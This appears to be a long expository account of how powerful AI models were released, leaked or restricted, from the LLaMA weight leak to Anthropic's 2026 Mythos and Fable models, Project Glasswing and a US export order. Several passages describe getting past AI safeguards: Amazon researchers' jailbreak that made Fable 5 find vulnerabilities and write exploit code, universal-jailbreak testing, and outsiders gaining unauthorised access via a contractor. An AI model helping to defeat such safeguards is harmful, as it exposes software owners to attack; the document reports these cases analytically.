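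EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model?* also argued that well-funded organisations in several countries were already building comparable models, and that the most dangerous 1% of actors would probably do more than 99% of the damage. It concluded that keeping the technology from those actors was futile, so it was better to let everyone else study it. Nobody had measured the 99% figure, and the argument works only if it is roughly right. If ordinary spammers and fraudsters do much of the harm, withholding a model can still help, because they are the least able to train their own.

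EleutherAI published the Pile, a large collection of training text, at the end of 2020. It then released the models GPT-Neo and GPT-J in 2021 and GPT-NeoX-20B in early 2022. EleutherAI says GPT-NeoX-20B was for a time the largest open-source language model in the world, though it had about a ninth as many parameters as GPT-3.

Some users accepted smaller, weaker copies of GPT-3 to avoid content filters. In April 2021 the maker of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3, began filtering players' stories to satisfy OpenAI's rules. A rival, NovelAI, soon offered annoyed players an unfiltered storytelling service built on EleutherAI's models.

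A model as good as GPT-3 took much longer than one as good as GPT-2 to reach people outside the companies. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* puts the gap at 23 months, ending in May 2022, when Meta released OPT-175B. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had trained a better model, Gopher, after only seven months, but it didn't announce Gopher for another year and never released it. A rich laboratory could therefore catch up quickly in private. Two students had been able to rebuild GPT-2 with donated computing time, but the public had to wait for a rich company to release a model as good as GPT-3.

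Meta's stated motive was scientific. The paper *OPT* said that models of this kind were hard to replicate without a lot of money and hard to study without their weights. Meta let anyone download the smaller OPT models but required researchers to apply for the largest, a policy it would use again with LLaMA. Two months later BigScience, an international research project, let anyone download BLOOM, a model slightly larger than GPT-3.

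### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion

In April 2022 OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions. OpenAI first gave access to a few hundred people and put everyone else on a waiting list, so that it could study misuse such as fake photographs of real people. In July it began inviting a million people from the list.

Stable Diffusion, from the London start-up Stability AI, gave people without access to DALL-E 2 a substitute in August 2022. German academics had published its underlying method in December 2021, months before DALL-E 2 appeared, so it wasn't a copy. Stability put the computing cost at about $600,000. The company planned to offer hosted access first and publish the weights later, but somebody leaked them 12 days after the hosted version opened, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Stability published them officially on 22 August,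 so the leak only made them available earlier than planned.

Stability's founder, Emad Mostaque, presented the release as a matter of principle, arguing that no small, unelected group should control such a powerful technology. His company also raised about $100 million within two months. It is hard to separate his principles from the company's commercial interests, since being the open alternative to OpenAI also made it attractive to investors.

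OpenAI dropped the DALL-E 2 waiting list on 28 September, five weeks after Stable Diffusion came out, and credited improvements to its safety systems. Competition may have hurried the decision, but OpenAI had been letting people in faster and faster since the spring, and most of the increase came before Stable Diffusion's release. OpenAI never published DALL-E 2's weights.

### How LLaMA got out

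Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. Meta reported that the 13-billion version beat GPT-3 on most tests despite being less than a tenth of its size, so people could run a model comparable to GPT-3 on a single graphics processor. Researchers at universities, public bodies, charities and companies could apply for the weights. Meta decided case by case, and its licence ruled out commercial use.

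On 3 March someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download all four models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which each downloader also passes the files on to others. Someone else then jokingly proposed adding the link to Meta's instructions page to save the company bandwidth. Nobody has publicly established who leaked the weights or why. The evidence fits equally well with an applicant tired of waiting, an approved researcher who objected to the rules, or a person showing off.

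Meta told reporters that some people had tried to get around its approval process, but it still thought its approach balanced responsibility and openness. It also sent copyright complaints to websites that hosted the weights or tools for downloading them. The complaints could get particular copies taken down but could not remove files already on people's computers.

Within a week of the leak, Georgi Gerganov, a programmer in Bulgaria, published llama.cpp, software that ran the smaller LLaMA models on an ordinary laptop. It stored each weight with less precision, which made the files several times smaller but lost some quality. LLaMA's small size probably contributed as much to its spread as the leak did. OPT-175B needed a rack of expensive processors, so far fewer people could have used a leaked copy of it.

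### Alpaca and the other derivatives

The original LLaMA could continue a text but wasn't trained to follow instructions. On 13 March a Stanford University group announced Alpaca, a version of the 7-billion-parameter model trained to follow them. The researchers used an OpenAI model to write 52,000 examples of instructions and answers for less than $500, then trained LLaMA on them for less than $100. In their own blind comparison, judges preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and the OpenAI model's 89 times.

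Alpaca was therefore partly a distillation of OpenAI's model. The Stanford group doesn't appear to have needed the leak, since Meta's programme was meant for university researchers like them. They published their data and method and asked Meta for permission before releasing any weights. At the end of March, a team led from the University of California, Berkeley, released Vicuna, another LLaMA derivative, as a file of differences that users had to add to the original weights. For most hobbyists, the leak was the practical way to get those weights.

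Later in 2023, other researchers at Berkeley tested models trained in this way and found that they had learned the hosted model's confident style without much of its factual accuracy. Human judges at first rated the imitations highly, but on tasks that the borrowed examples didn't cover, the training barely narrowed the gap with the hosted model.

The leak also didn't end the demand for replication. The leaked copy was enough for hobbyists, but companies couldn't lawfully build products on LLaMA. In April the company Together and its partners began publishing RedPajama, a recreation of LLaMA's training data. In May the start-up MosaicML released MPT-7B, which businesses could use freely and which was similar in quality to the smallest LLaMA. MosaicML put the training cost at about $200,000.

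### The senators' letter and Llama 2

On 6 June Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They argued that Meta should have known LLaMA would spread, given how few safeguards it had, and asked how the company had assessed the risks. In their example, ChatGPT refused to write a note in which the writer pretends to be someone's son and asks for money, while LLaMA wrote it.

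Six weeks later, on 18 July, Meta released Llama 2 far more widely. Anyone who accepted the licence could download the weights and use them commercially, unless their company's products had more than 700 million monthly users. Meta added versions trained to refuse harmful requests and held back a 34-billion-parameter version because it hadn't had time to test it enough. The letter may have encouraged the extra safety work, but it didn't persuade Meta to tighten access.

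Meta may have had reasons other than the leak to give up case-by-case approval, which it was defending in March and had dropped by July. In between, outsiders had improved LLaMA for free, and Zuckerberg told investors in April that Meta would benefit if the industry standardised on its tools and improved them. Meta also reported more than 100,000 requests for access to the first LLaMA, far more than it could sensibly have vetted one at a time.

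But Meta had other reasons. It had given models away before the leak, including most of the OPT family. It made its money from advertising, so unlike OpenAI it had no large business selling access to models. According to Commey, Meta's case for its later Llama models was as much about commerce as safety. Meta began training Llama 2 in January 2023, before it announced LLaMA, though that doesn't show when it settled the licence. MPT-7B and similar models were also about to attract the business users whom LLaMA's licence excluded.

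No public statement or document shows that Meta changed its policy because of the leak. Most likely, the leak made an already attractive decision to release weights more widely easier, by showing Meta what outsiders would do with them and making case-by-case approval look pointless. A company that sold access to its model would probably have stopped sharing weights instead.

### The models that didn't leak

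The weights of GPT-3, GPT-4, DALL-E 2 and Google's PaLM have never appeared in public, although millions of people have used some of these models. Gopher, which DeepMind never offered to the public, hasn't leaked either. Someone may have quietly stolen copies, but if the weights had been easy to get, curiosity or resentment alone would have led someone to publish them. Demand for GPT-4 in 2023 was surely at least as strong as demand for LLaMA.

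A dishonest user of a hosted model can share a login, as later happened with Mythos, but has no weights to post. An approved user of LLaMA had the whole model on a disk, so one careless recipient, or anyone else with access to a recipient's copy, could leak it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that a licence is little help once people have the weights. Chinese military researchers allegedly used Meta's models even though the licence prohibited it.

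A hosted model can still be stolen. In October 2022, intruders broke into the systems of NovelAI, which by then also sold AI-generated images, and its image model was soon circulating on file-sharing networks. NovelAI was small, though, and a leading laboratory can spend much more on security.

In January 2024, a model from the French company Mistral leaked much as LLaMA probably had. It appeared online under the name Miqu, with its origin uncertain, and Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. Mistral had watermarked the copies it gave out, which can help a company trace a leak and may make recipients more careful, but the weights were already public by the time anyone read the watermark.

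## Claude Mythos Preview and the organisations chosen to use it

Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview to its partners as a hosted model, so the partners had no weights to leak. Even so, a few outsiders were using it from 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced it. Nine weeks later, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public but blocked its use for most cybersecurity work.

The public had already heard of Mythos through a draft blog post exposed by a misconfigured publishing system, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. In the draft, Anthropic predicted a wave of models that would exploit software flaws far faster than defenders could respond.

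### What the model could do

Most large programs contain mistakes, called vulnerabilities, that an attacker can use to crash a computer or take control of it. A working method of attacking through a vulnerability is called an exploit. Vulnerabilities can survive for decades because few people have the skill to find them. Anthropic's announcement of 7 April, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that Mythos Preview found thousands of vulnerabilities in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The developers had not known about any of them, and the model found nearly all of them without human guidance.

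Anthropic described three security problems that developers had already fixed. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let anyone crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching it. For the third, the model combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, to let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine.

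The Linux attack is the closest of the three to what worried Anthropic most. A single flaw is often of little use to an attacker. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic explain that Mythos Preview could turn flaws into components of an attack and combine them into a complete one. They give this ability as one of the main reasons for the limited release.

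Mythos Preview was good at hacking because it was good at writing and reasoning about code in general, so the hacking ability Anthropic feared was hard to separate from the coding ability most customers wanted. Anthropic said it needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and that it would try new ones on a weaker model first. It didn't plan to ever release Mythos Preview to the public, but it hoped to release later models of the same class.

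Outside testers also found the model unusually capable. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that the model was the first to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-stage cyberattacks. XBOW, a security company, called it a "significant step up over all existing models" in a test of attacks on websites. Anthropic selected these results for its update, but the institute is a government body and doesn't profit from sales of the model.

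### Who got in

Anthropic named 11 launch partners. Nine were large technology companies: Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom, and the network and security firms Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. The other two were the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software but didn't publish a full list, as Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026) reported.

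The programme, called Project Glasswing, included up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Anthropic also donated $4 million to groups that support open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. The Linux Foundation received $2.5 million for two security projects, and the Apache Software Foundation received $1.5 million. The credits presumably cost Anthropic less than their face value, because it only had to supply the computing. Once partners used up their credits, they would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

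In April, Anthropic published little about how it had chosen members, beyond saying that their software was important. Open-source maintainers could apply through an existing programme, but the announcement described no way for other organisations to apply or for anyone to appeal.

Anthropic explained more about its choice of members on 2 June, when it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) states that a successful attack on any new member's code could be catastrophic, and that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Many supplied power, water, health care or communications, which the first group had barely covered. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, were among the new members, according to a Financial Times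 report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 21 April that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had no access to Mythos Preview. This was the most surprising omission, because CISA helps to protect American banks, power plants and other essential services from cyberattacks. The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications, was using the model, even though its parent, the Defense Department, had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". A testing centre in the Commerce Department reportedly had access too.

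CISA's lack of access may not have been Anthropic's choice. Anthropic had briefed the agency on what the model could do, and the White House's national cyber director was negotiating access for civilian agencies. CISA had also lost more than a third of its staff, and Axios couldn't establish whether turmoil there had slowed the agency down. Anthropic and CISA declined to comment.

CISA got full access in June, about two months after the launch. Even then, the White House hadn't given it clear rules for using the model, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026). By July it was reportedly scanning government code for flaws (Stanciuc, 2026, *US cyber agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos to audit government code*). Anthropic's approval was therefore only one of several things CISA needed before it could start work.

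### The unauthorised users

Bloomberg disclosed the unauthorised use on the same day that Axios reported CISA's absence. The group, which met on Discord, had got in through a contractor's environment. Doyle (2026), in *Rogue users allegedly access Anthropic’s restricted Claude Mythos model*, describes many attempts before the group succeeded.

The group said it was using the model to build simple websites, according to Tech Brew. It could have built those with a model already on sale. Its members seem to have acted more out of curiosity about unreleased models than out of a need for this one or a complaint about how Anthropic had chosen its partners. Meanwhile, the organisations with the best claim to the model, such as those running power grids and hospitals, waited until June or later for Anthropic to admit them.

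Anthropic replied that it was investigating the report and had no evidence that the access had affected its systems. According to VKTR, in late April it still hadn't confirmed whether it had cut the group off or whether anyone in the group had used the model's offensive abilities. The claim about harmless websites therefore rests on the group's account and what it showed reporters.

### Was the danger overstated or the security inadequate?

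The disclosure seemed to leave Anthropic with two embarrassing explanations. Either the model was as dangerous as Anthropic had said, and the company should have guarded it better, or ordinary security was good enough, and perhaps the model wasn't so dangerous. Hart took the first view in *Anthropic’s Mythos breach was humiliating*, arguing that there was no good excuse for letting intruders into a model too dangerous for public release.

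But both explanations could be true, since Anthropic could have exaggerated the danger and still protected the model badly. In principle, both could also be false. One breach doesn't show that the precautions were unreasonable, because good security makes a breach less likely without ruling it out, and a company that admits dozens of organisations, each with many employees and suppliers, will sometimes be unlucky.

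Bad luck is a poor explanation, though, because Anthropic's monitoring seems to have failed when it had only about 50 organisations to watch. The group got in on the first day and was still using the model two weeks later. Anthropic said it was investigating "the report", which suggests, but does not prove, that it learned of the access from journalists.

How serious that failure was depends on whom Anthropic was trying to keep out. It had warned that releasing a model like Mythos without safeguards would make it much cheaper and easier for almost anyone to exploit flawed software. Access by a handful of hobbyists doesn't have that effect, and the restriction still kept the model from millions of people. But if the aim was to keep out a hostile government, one unnoticed route was enough to defeat that aim.

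The breach doesn't show how dangerous the model is, because the people who gained access used it to build websites. Checks of the model's findings are better evidence. By 22 May, security firms had examined 1,752 flaws in open-source software that Mythos Preview had rated as serious. About 91% were real, but only 62% were both real and serious. The model's rating was therefore too high in more than a third of these cases, but more than a thousand of the flaws were serious.

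Anthropic acknowledged that many public models could already find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones, and outside researchers tested how closely those models could match Mythos. If the public models came close, Anthropic could have been right that Mythos's abilities were dangerous but have overestimated how much restricting access would reduce the danger.

### Who should decide which defenders get help?

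The unauthorised use raised doubts about whether the restriction worked. Other critics questioned whether Anthropic should have been choosing the users at all. RUSI's questions about tiers of access apply to Glasswing, in which a private company decided who could defend themselves with the most capable tool then known.

By Daniels and Sabin's conditions, Glasswing did best on relevance, because even an organisation that Anthropic left out could accept that the number of people an attack would hurt was a reasonable consideration. It did worse on publicity, because the criteria were vague in April and there was no full list of members. The announcement also offered no appeal, and no outside body could require one. Anthropic suggested that an independent organisation might be the best place for such work "in the medium term". But in October Anthropic replaced Glasswing's separate access arrangements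 with three tiers open to applicants, and defenders still applied to Anthropic.

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* described the commercial side of this power. Security companies had long competed on staff, data and equipment, and now also competed for access to models. Organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. OpenAI was similarly vetting defenders for a less restricted version of GPT-5.5.

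Two of the launch partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, so they could use Mythos to improve those products while competitors outside the programme could not. Axios didn't show that members had won customers this way, and treated it as something to watch for. Some advantage for large companies was hard to avoid, because Anthropic chose organisations whose software many people depend on, and for-profit companies with that many users tend to be rich already.

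A third objection was that outsiders couldn't check much of the case for secrecy. Anthropic decided who got the model and was also the main source of evidence that it needed restricting. When the company announced the model, its researchers wrote that more than 99% of the vulnerabilities the model had found were still unpatched, so describing them would have helped attackers.

Anthropic did offer a partial check. For many of the unpatched flaws, it published a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from the full description of the flaw. Changing even one letter of the description produces a completely different string. When Anthropic later publishes the description, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the company had written the same text in April. This stops Anthropic from inventing discoveries afterwards, but it doesn't let anyone judge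 in the meantime how serious the flaws are or whether the total is right.

Anthropic answered the complaint about private power partly by saying that members' work would also protect people who weren't members. When Apple or Microsoft fixes its operating system, every user gets the fix. This is a good reply for widely shared software, but a weaker one for a hospital or utility that runs programs written only for itself, which no member is likely to scan.

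Anthropic also described the arrangement as temporary. In August it said Glasswing had given defenders time to find and fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached malicious actors. During this defender-first window, Anthropic could also withdraw a member's access if something went wrong. But a head start for 50 organisations left out almost everyone who had something to defend. By June Glasswing had roughly 200 members, while Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. The members were at most 0.2% of that number.

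### What Glasswing fixed

A head start is useful only if defenders fix flaws before attackers find them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May reported that the partners had together found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they or Anthropic rated high or critical. Most partners had each found hundreds. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects a large share of websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them rated high or critical. Several partners told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

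The clearest success was at Mozilla, which found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing the model. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model. Mozilla has its own engineers and can send fixes out in an ordinary update, so Firefox users benefited without needing access to Mythos. A partner bank also used the model to detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer, but this did not help other banks' customers.

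Progress was much slower in open-source software. Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 projects, many of which other software depends on. These are its figures for serious flaws:

| Stage reached by 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---:|
| The model rated a flaw as serious | 6,202 |
| People checked the finding | 1,752 |
| They confirmed that the flaw was real | 1,587 |
| They confirmed that it was real and serious | 1,094 |
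| Anthropic reported a serious flaw to maintainers | about 530 |
| Maintainers patched it | 75 |

Some of the 530 reports had not been checked first, because certain maintainers asked to see findings immediately. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Reveals Claude Mythos AI Helped Discover More Than 10,000 Vulnerabilities* reports 97 patches, including those for less serious flaws.

Maintainers had patched about one in seven of the serious flaws they knew about. Anthropic reasonably pointed out that many reports were recent, that it normally gives maintainers 90 days before publishing the details, and that its count probably missed some patches. But it acknowledged a more basic problem, that maintainers couldn't keep up. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Many were already dealing with a flood of poor bug reports written by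 other people's AI systems.

More access to Mythos wouldn't have solved that problem, and might have made it worse by producing more reports. Over three weeks that spring, companies used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that Anthropic sold publicly, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in their own code. The two totals aren't directly comparable, since the flaws may have differed in seriousness. Anthropic attributed the difference to companies being able to repair their own software, while open-source fixes usually had to go through volunteers. Many defenders probably needed people to write and check patches more than they needed the best model.

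By October the number of verified vulnerabilities found by Glasswing had risen to more than 129,000, according to the Japanese security news article *Anthropic、Cyber Verification Programを拡張* (三村, 2026). Some of these may still have been open to attack. On 8 October Anthropic (2026) wrote of the project that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". The company started offering open-source projects free regular scans and sending engineers to help organisations that protect power grids, water systems and transport networks.

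Nobody can say how many attacks Glasswing prevented, because that depends on which flaws attackers would have found and when. The fixes made by the partners and Mozilla are good evidence that early access helped organisations able to repair their own software. The open-source figures suggest a few months' head start was too short for many of the others.

### From Mythos to Fable

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to the organisations that already had Mythos Preview. Both releases use the same underlying model. Anthropic put safeguards on Fable 5 and lifted the cybersecurity safeguards for Mythos 5.

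The safeguards use classifiers, separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse. When a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or a possible attempt to distil the model, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told. According to Anthropic's early data, this affected fewer than 5% of sessions, and in the rest Fable 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5.

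Anthropic had invited people to look for universal jailbreaks, which are ways of wording requests that get past the safeguards on almost any subject. Outsiders found none in more than 1,000 hours of testing, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic conceded that it probably couldn't prevent them all. It hoped to make them slow and expensive enough that it could detect an attacker before much harm was done, and to help with detection it began retaining records of all use of both models for 30 days.

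The release therefore gave everyone access to most of the model's abilities but withheld the one that had prompted the restriction. A programmer could use Fable 5 to rewrite a large program, but a security researcher who wanted to test that program for weaknesses might get answers from the weaker model instead. Bloomberg headlined its 2026 report *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities*. OpenAI, by contrast, had eventually published all of GPT-2.

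A US government order soon interrupted access to both new models, but Anthropic later restored it. In August Anthropic began letting business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5 through a security product. The customers received a list of flaws and suggested fixes but couldn't give the model their own instructions, which made the model harder to use for an attack. Anthropic also set aside $35 million in credits for organisations working on open-source security.

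In October, Anthropic opened Mythos 5.1 to security teams that applied and qualified through its Cyber Verification Program, and the Glasswing members moved into one of the programme's three tiers (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). The arrangement stayed the same when the company released Fable 5.2 to all users and Mythos 5.2 to approved ones on 9 November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes one model with two sets of safeguards.

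By then Mythos was no longer Anthropic's only strong hacking model. On the company's test of simulated cyberattacks, Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3%. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that Claude Opus 5.5, a cheaper model on general sale, scored 67.6% without its safeguards, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic therefore restricted hacking on Opus too, and approved security teams could apply to use either model with fewer blocks. By November, Anthropic had moved from restricting a model, as it did in April, to restricting a kind of use across several models, which denied outsiders much less.

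### Why Anthropic opened the model

Anthropic attributed the timing of the release to better safeguards. Dianne Penn, its head of product management for research, told Fortune (2026) that the timing was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails". This fits what the company said in April, before it faced much public pressure, and the release itself, in which safeguards blocked the abilities Anthropic had said it was worried about.

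On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it had yet to develop safeguards strong enough for a general release. One week later it announced that it had them. It is unlikely to have built and tested them in a week, so the work was probably nearly finished on 2 June and the first statement was cautiously worded. Anthropic also seems to have accepted less precise safeguards than it wanted. On 2 June it described the difficulty as making safeguards both strong and precise, but it deliberately made those on Fable 5 imprecise so that it could release the model sooner, and it admitted that they would block harmless requests.

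Anthropic also had a financial reason to hurry towards a general release. Just before the June expansion, it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion and confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, RTTNews reported. Most of its customers wanted a better model for programming or office work and had no use for exploits, so it lost sales to them every month that it kept Mythos to Glasswing members. Even imprecise safeguards solved this commercial problem well, because they mainly inconvenienced security researchers and biologists while everyone else could buy the model. Fable 5 also cost less than half as much to use as Mythos Preview. If lower running costs made that price possible, they may have made a general release practical as well.

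But revenue doesn't explain why Anthropic held the model back in April, or why it kept the cybersecurity block when companies were eager to pay for the blocked abilities. Selling a restricted version to selected customers still let it earn something from those abilities, which is why Axios thought selective access gave the AI companies the best of both worlds.

Competition probably added to the hurry. OpenAI had introduced a restricted cybersecurity model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, about a week after Mythos. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within six to twelve months, and thought some might release them without safeguards. If so, withholding Mythos would protect the public less each month, while Anthropic would keep losing just as much in sales.

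Pressure from those shut out doesn't explain the release of Fable 5 well. The organisations lobbying Anthropic wanted the abilities that Fable 5 blocked, so its release didn't satisfy them. The Discord group's access doesn't seem to have sped up the release either, and a breach would have been a reason for more caution. Anthropic insisted that new members meet its security requirements, possibly in response to the breach, though it could have had the same rule from the start.

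Pressure more plausibly helped to widen Glasswing itself. Anthropic said that conversations with industry and governments had informed how it expanded the programme, and the organisations it added in June came from sectors it had largely missed in April. Even this is uncertain, because Anthropic had already promised in April to expand the work and might have chosen much the same organisations without any lobbying. The safeguards probably determined what Anthropic released to the public, while revenue and competition probably had more influence on the timing.

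## Exclusion by nationality: the June 2026 order and the resale of Claude

Anthropic decided who could use Mythos until 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered it to cut off every foreign national from its two newest models. For 18 days, access depended on nationality, regardless of intended use. People in China had already faced a similar restriction for years, because Anthropic doesn't offer Claude there, and many bought access from resellers.

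### The order of 12 June

The government's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, three days after the public release of Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners both inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter. The law firm Greenberg Traurig wrote in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it knew of no earlier case in which the United States had used export controls against a particular frontier model.

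Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An account shows who is paying, which may be a business with thousands of employees from dozens of countries. Some of those employees use the model through their company's own software and never log in to Claude, and Greenberg Traurig warned that this indirect use could also break the rules. Anthropic's less powerful models, such as Opus 4.8, remained available.

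Dragos, Cisco and some other members of Project Glasswing kept using the older Mythos Preview, which the order didn't name. According to heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos*, these other members told Bloomberg so but didn't confirm it publicly. Constantin pointed out that they kept access through luck in how the export rule was worded, not on merit. JPMorgan Chase, another member, cut off access for its staff in Hong Kong.

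It's less clear what ENISA lost. Heise, citing Bloomberg, lists it among the Glasswing participants whose access ended. But earlier in June, Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reported that the two sides were still discussing how to make future access secure. Six days after the order, The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic under a US export cloud* still described an offer. ENISA probably lost promised access rather than a working account.

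### The government's reasons

The administration said it feared that hostile users could jailbreak the models. Anthropic has confirmed that researchers at Amazon, its largest investor, had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and that in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic disputes that it mattered. It repeated the tests and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight other models it tried could write the same exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's cheapest. If that is right, attackers could still get the same help from other models after Fable 5 went offline.

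Anthropic had an interest in that result, but Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford and former head of security at Facebook, reached the same conclusion after reading an analysis of Amazon's research. In ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026), he says that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the order. He adds that the order was about the dumbest thing the administration could do if it wanted to beat China in AI. Stamos also works for an AI security company and can't speak for a whole industry, but a broad group of other experts also criticised the order.

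David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, blamed Anthropic. He said the administration had told Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, about the jailbreak, and that Amodei had dismissed the risk and refused to fix it. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. The two accounts agree that Anthropic argued this particular jailbreak wasn't serious. Sacks also complained that Amodei had come to Washington in April and frightened everyone by describing Mythos as a cyberweapon, although he conceded that there was some truth in that description.

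*White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that the White House also acted because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. The report relied on one unnamed person, and the suspicion remains unconfirmed. It was unclear which group was involved, how it had got in or how the White House had learned of the suspected access. Anthropic said officials hadn't mentioned Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak and the export controls.

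Concern about Chinese intelligence would help explain why the order singled out foreigners, even though it also shut out British hospitals and Anthropic's own engineers. A jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal, so a ban on foreign users does little about it. But Mythos 5 was only three days old, so a group that had already got into Mythos had most likely got into the Preview, which the order left running. Officials may also have turned to export controls, which are designed to separate foreigners from Americans, because they had few other ways to stop a release. Ten days earlier, on 2 June, Trump had signed an executive order that ruled out compulsory licensing of AI models.

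### How access returned

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter in which the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, gave his reasons for lifting the controls. Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to its strongest models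 and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research.

Anthropic still considered the jailbreak minor, but it had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It admitted that the classifier would also block more harmless coding requests. Within days of everyone regaining access to Fable 5, some users were complaining that it refused basic biology questions and handled fewer coding tasks than before, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

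These concessions were probably the main reason the government relented. Lutnick cited them, and Anthropic had good reason to offer them because it was preparing to sell shares. Bove notes that the government's ability to switch off Anthropic's models at will could have hindered the sale. Amodei's meeting with Trump at the G7 summit in France seems to have helped too.

Foreign pressure seems to have achieved little. Britain's government asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). American organisations got Mythos 5 back first, and when the controls ended, Anthropic was still negotiating with the US government over access for foreign Glasswing members.

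Anthropic objected to the procedure as well as the facts. It said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent and fair process set out in law. The order met Daniels and Sabin's conditions poorly, since the letter gave few reasons and foreign users had nowhere to appeal. Anthropic could at least negotiate, though it had offered no appeal against its own choice of Glasswing members either.

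### OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI accepted limits before its model came out. On 26 June it offered GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 unnamed customers, saying the administration had requested this. ABC News reported that the administration had approved these customers, but OpenAI's announcement says only that the company had shared their participation with the government.

OpenAI judged that Sol was better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at carrying out attacks, and that it didn't cross the company's risk threshold. But it conceded that there might be unforeseen risks, especially if people combined the model with other tools. OpenAI objected to the government's role in the release, saying such a process shouldn't become the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, developers and businesses. It still complied with the request, two weeks after its main rival had lost its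 newest models because of a government letter.

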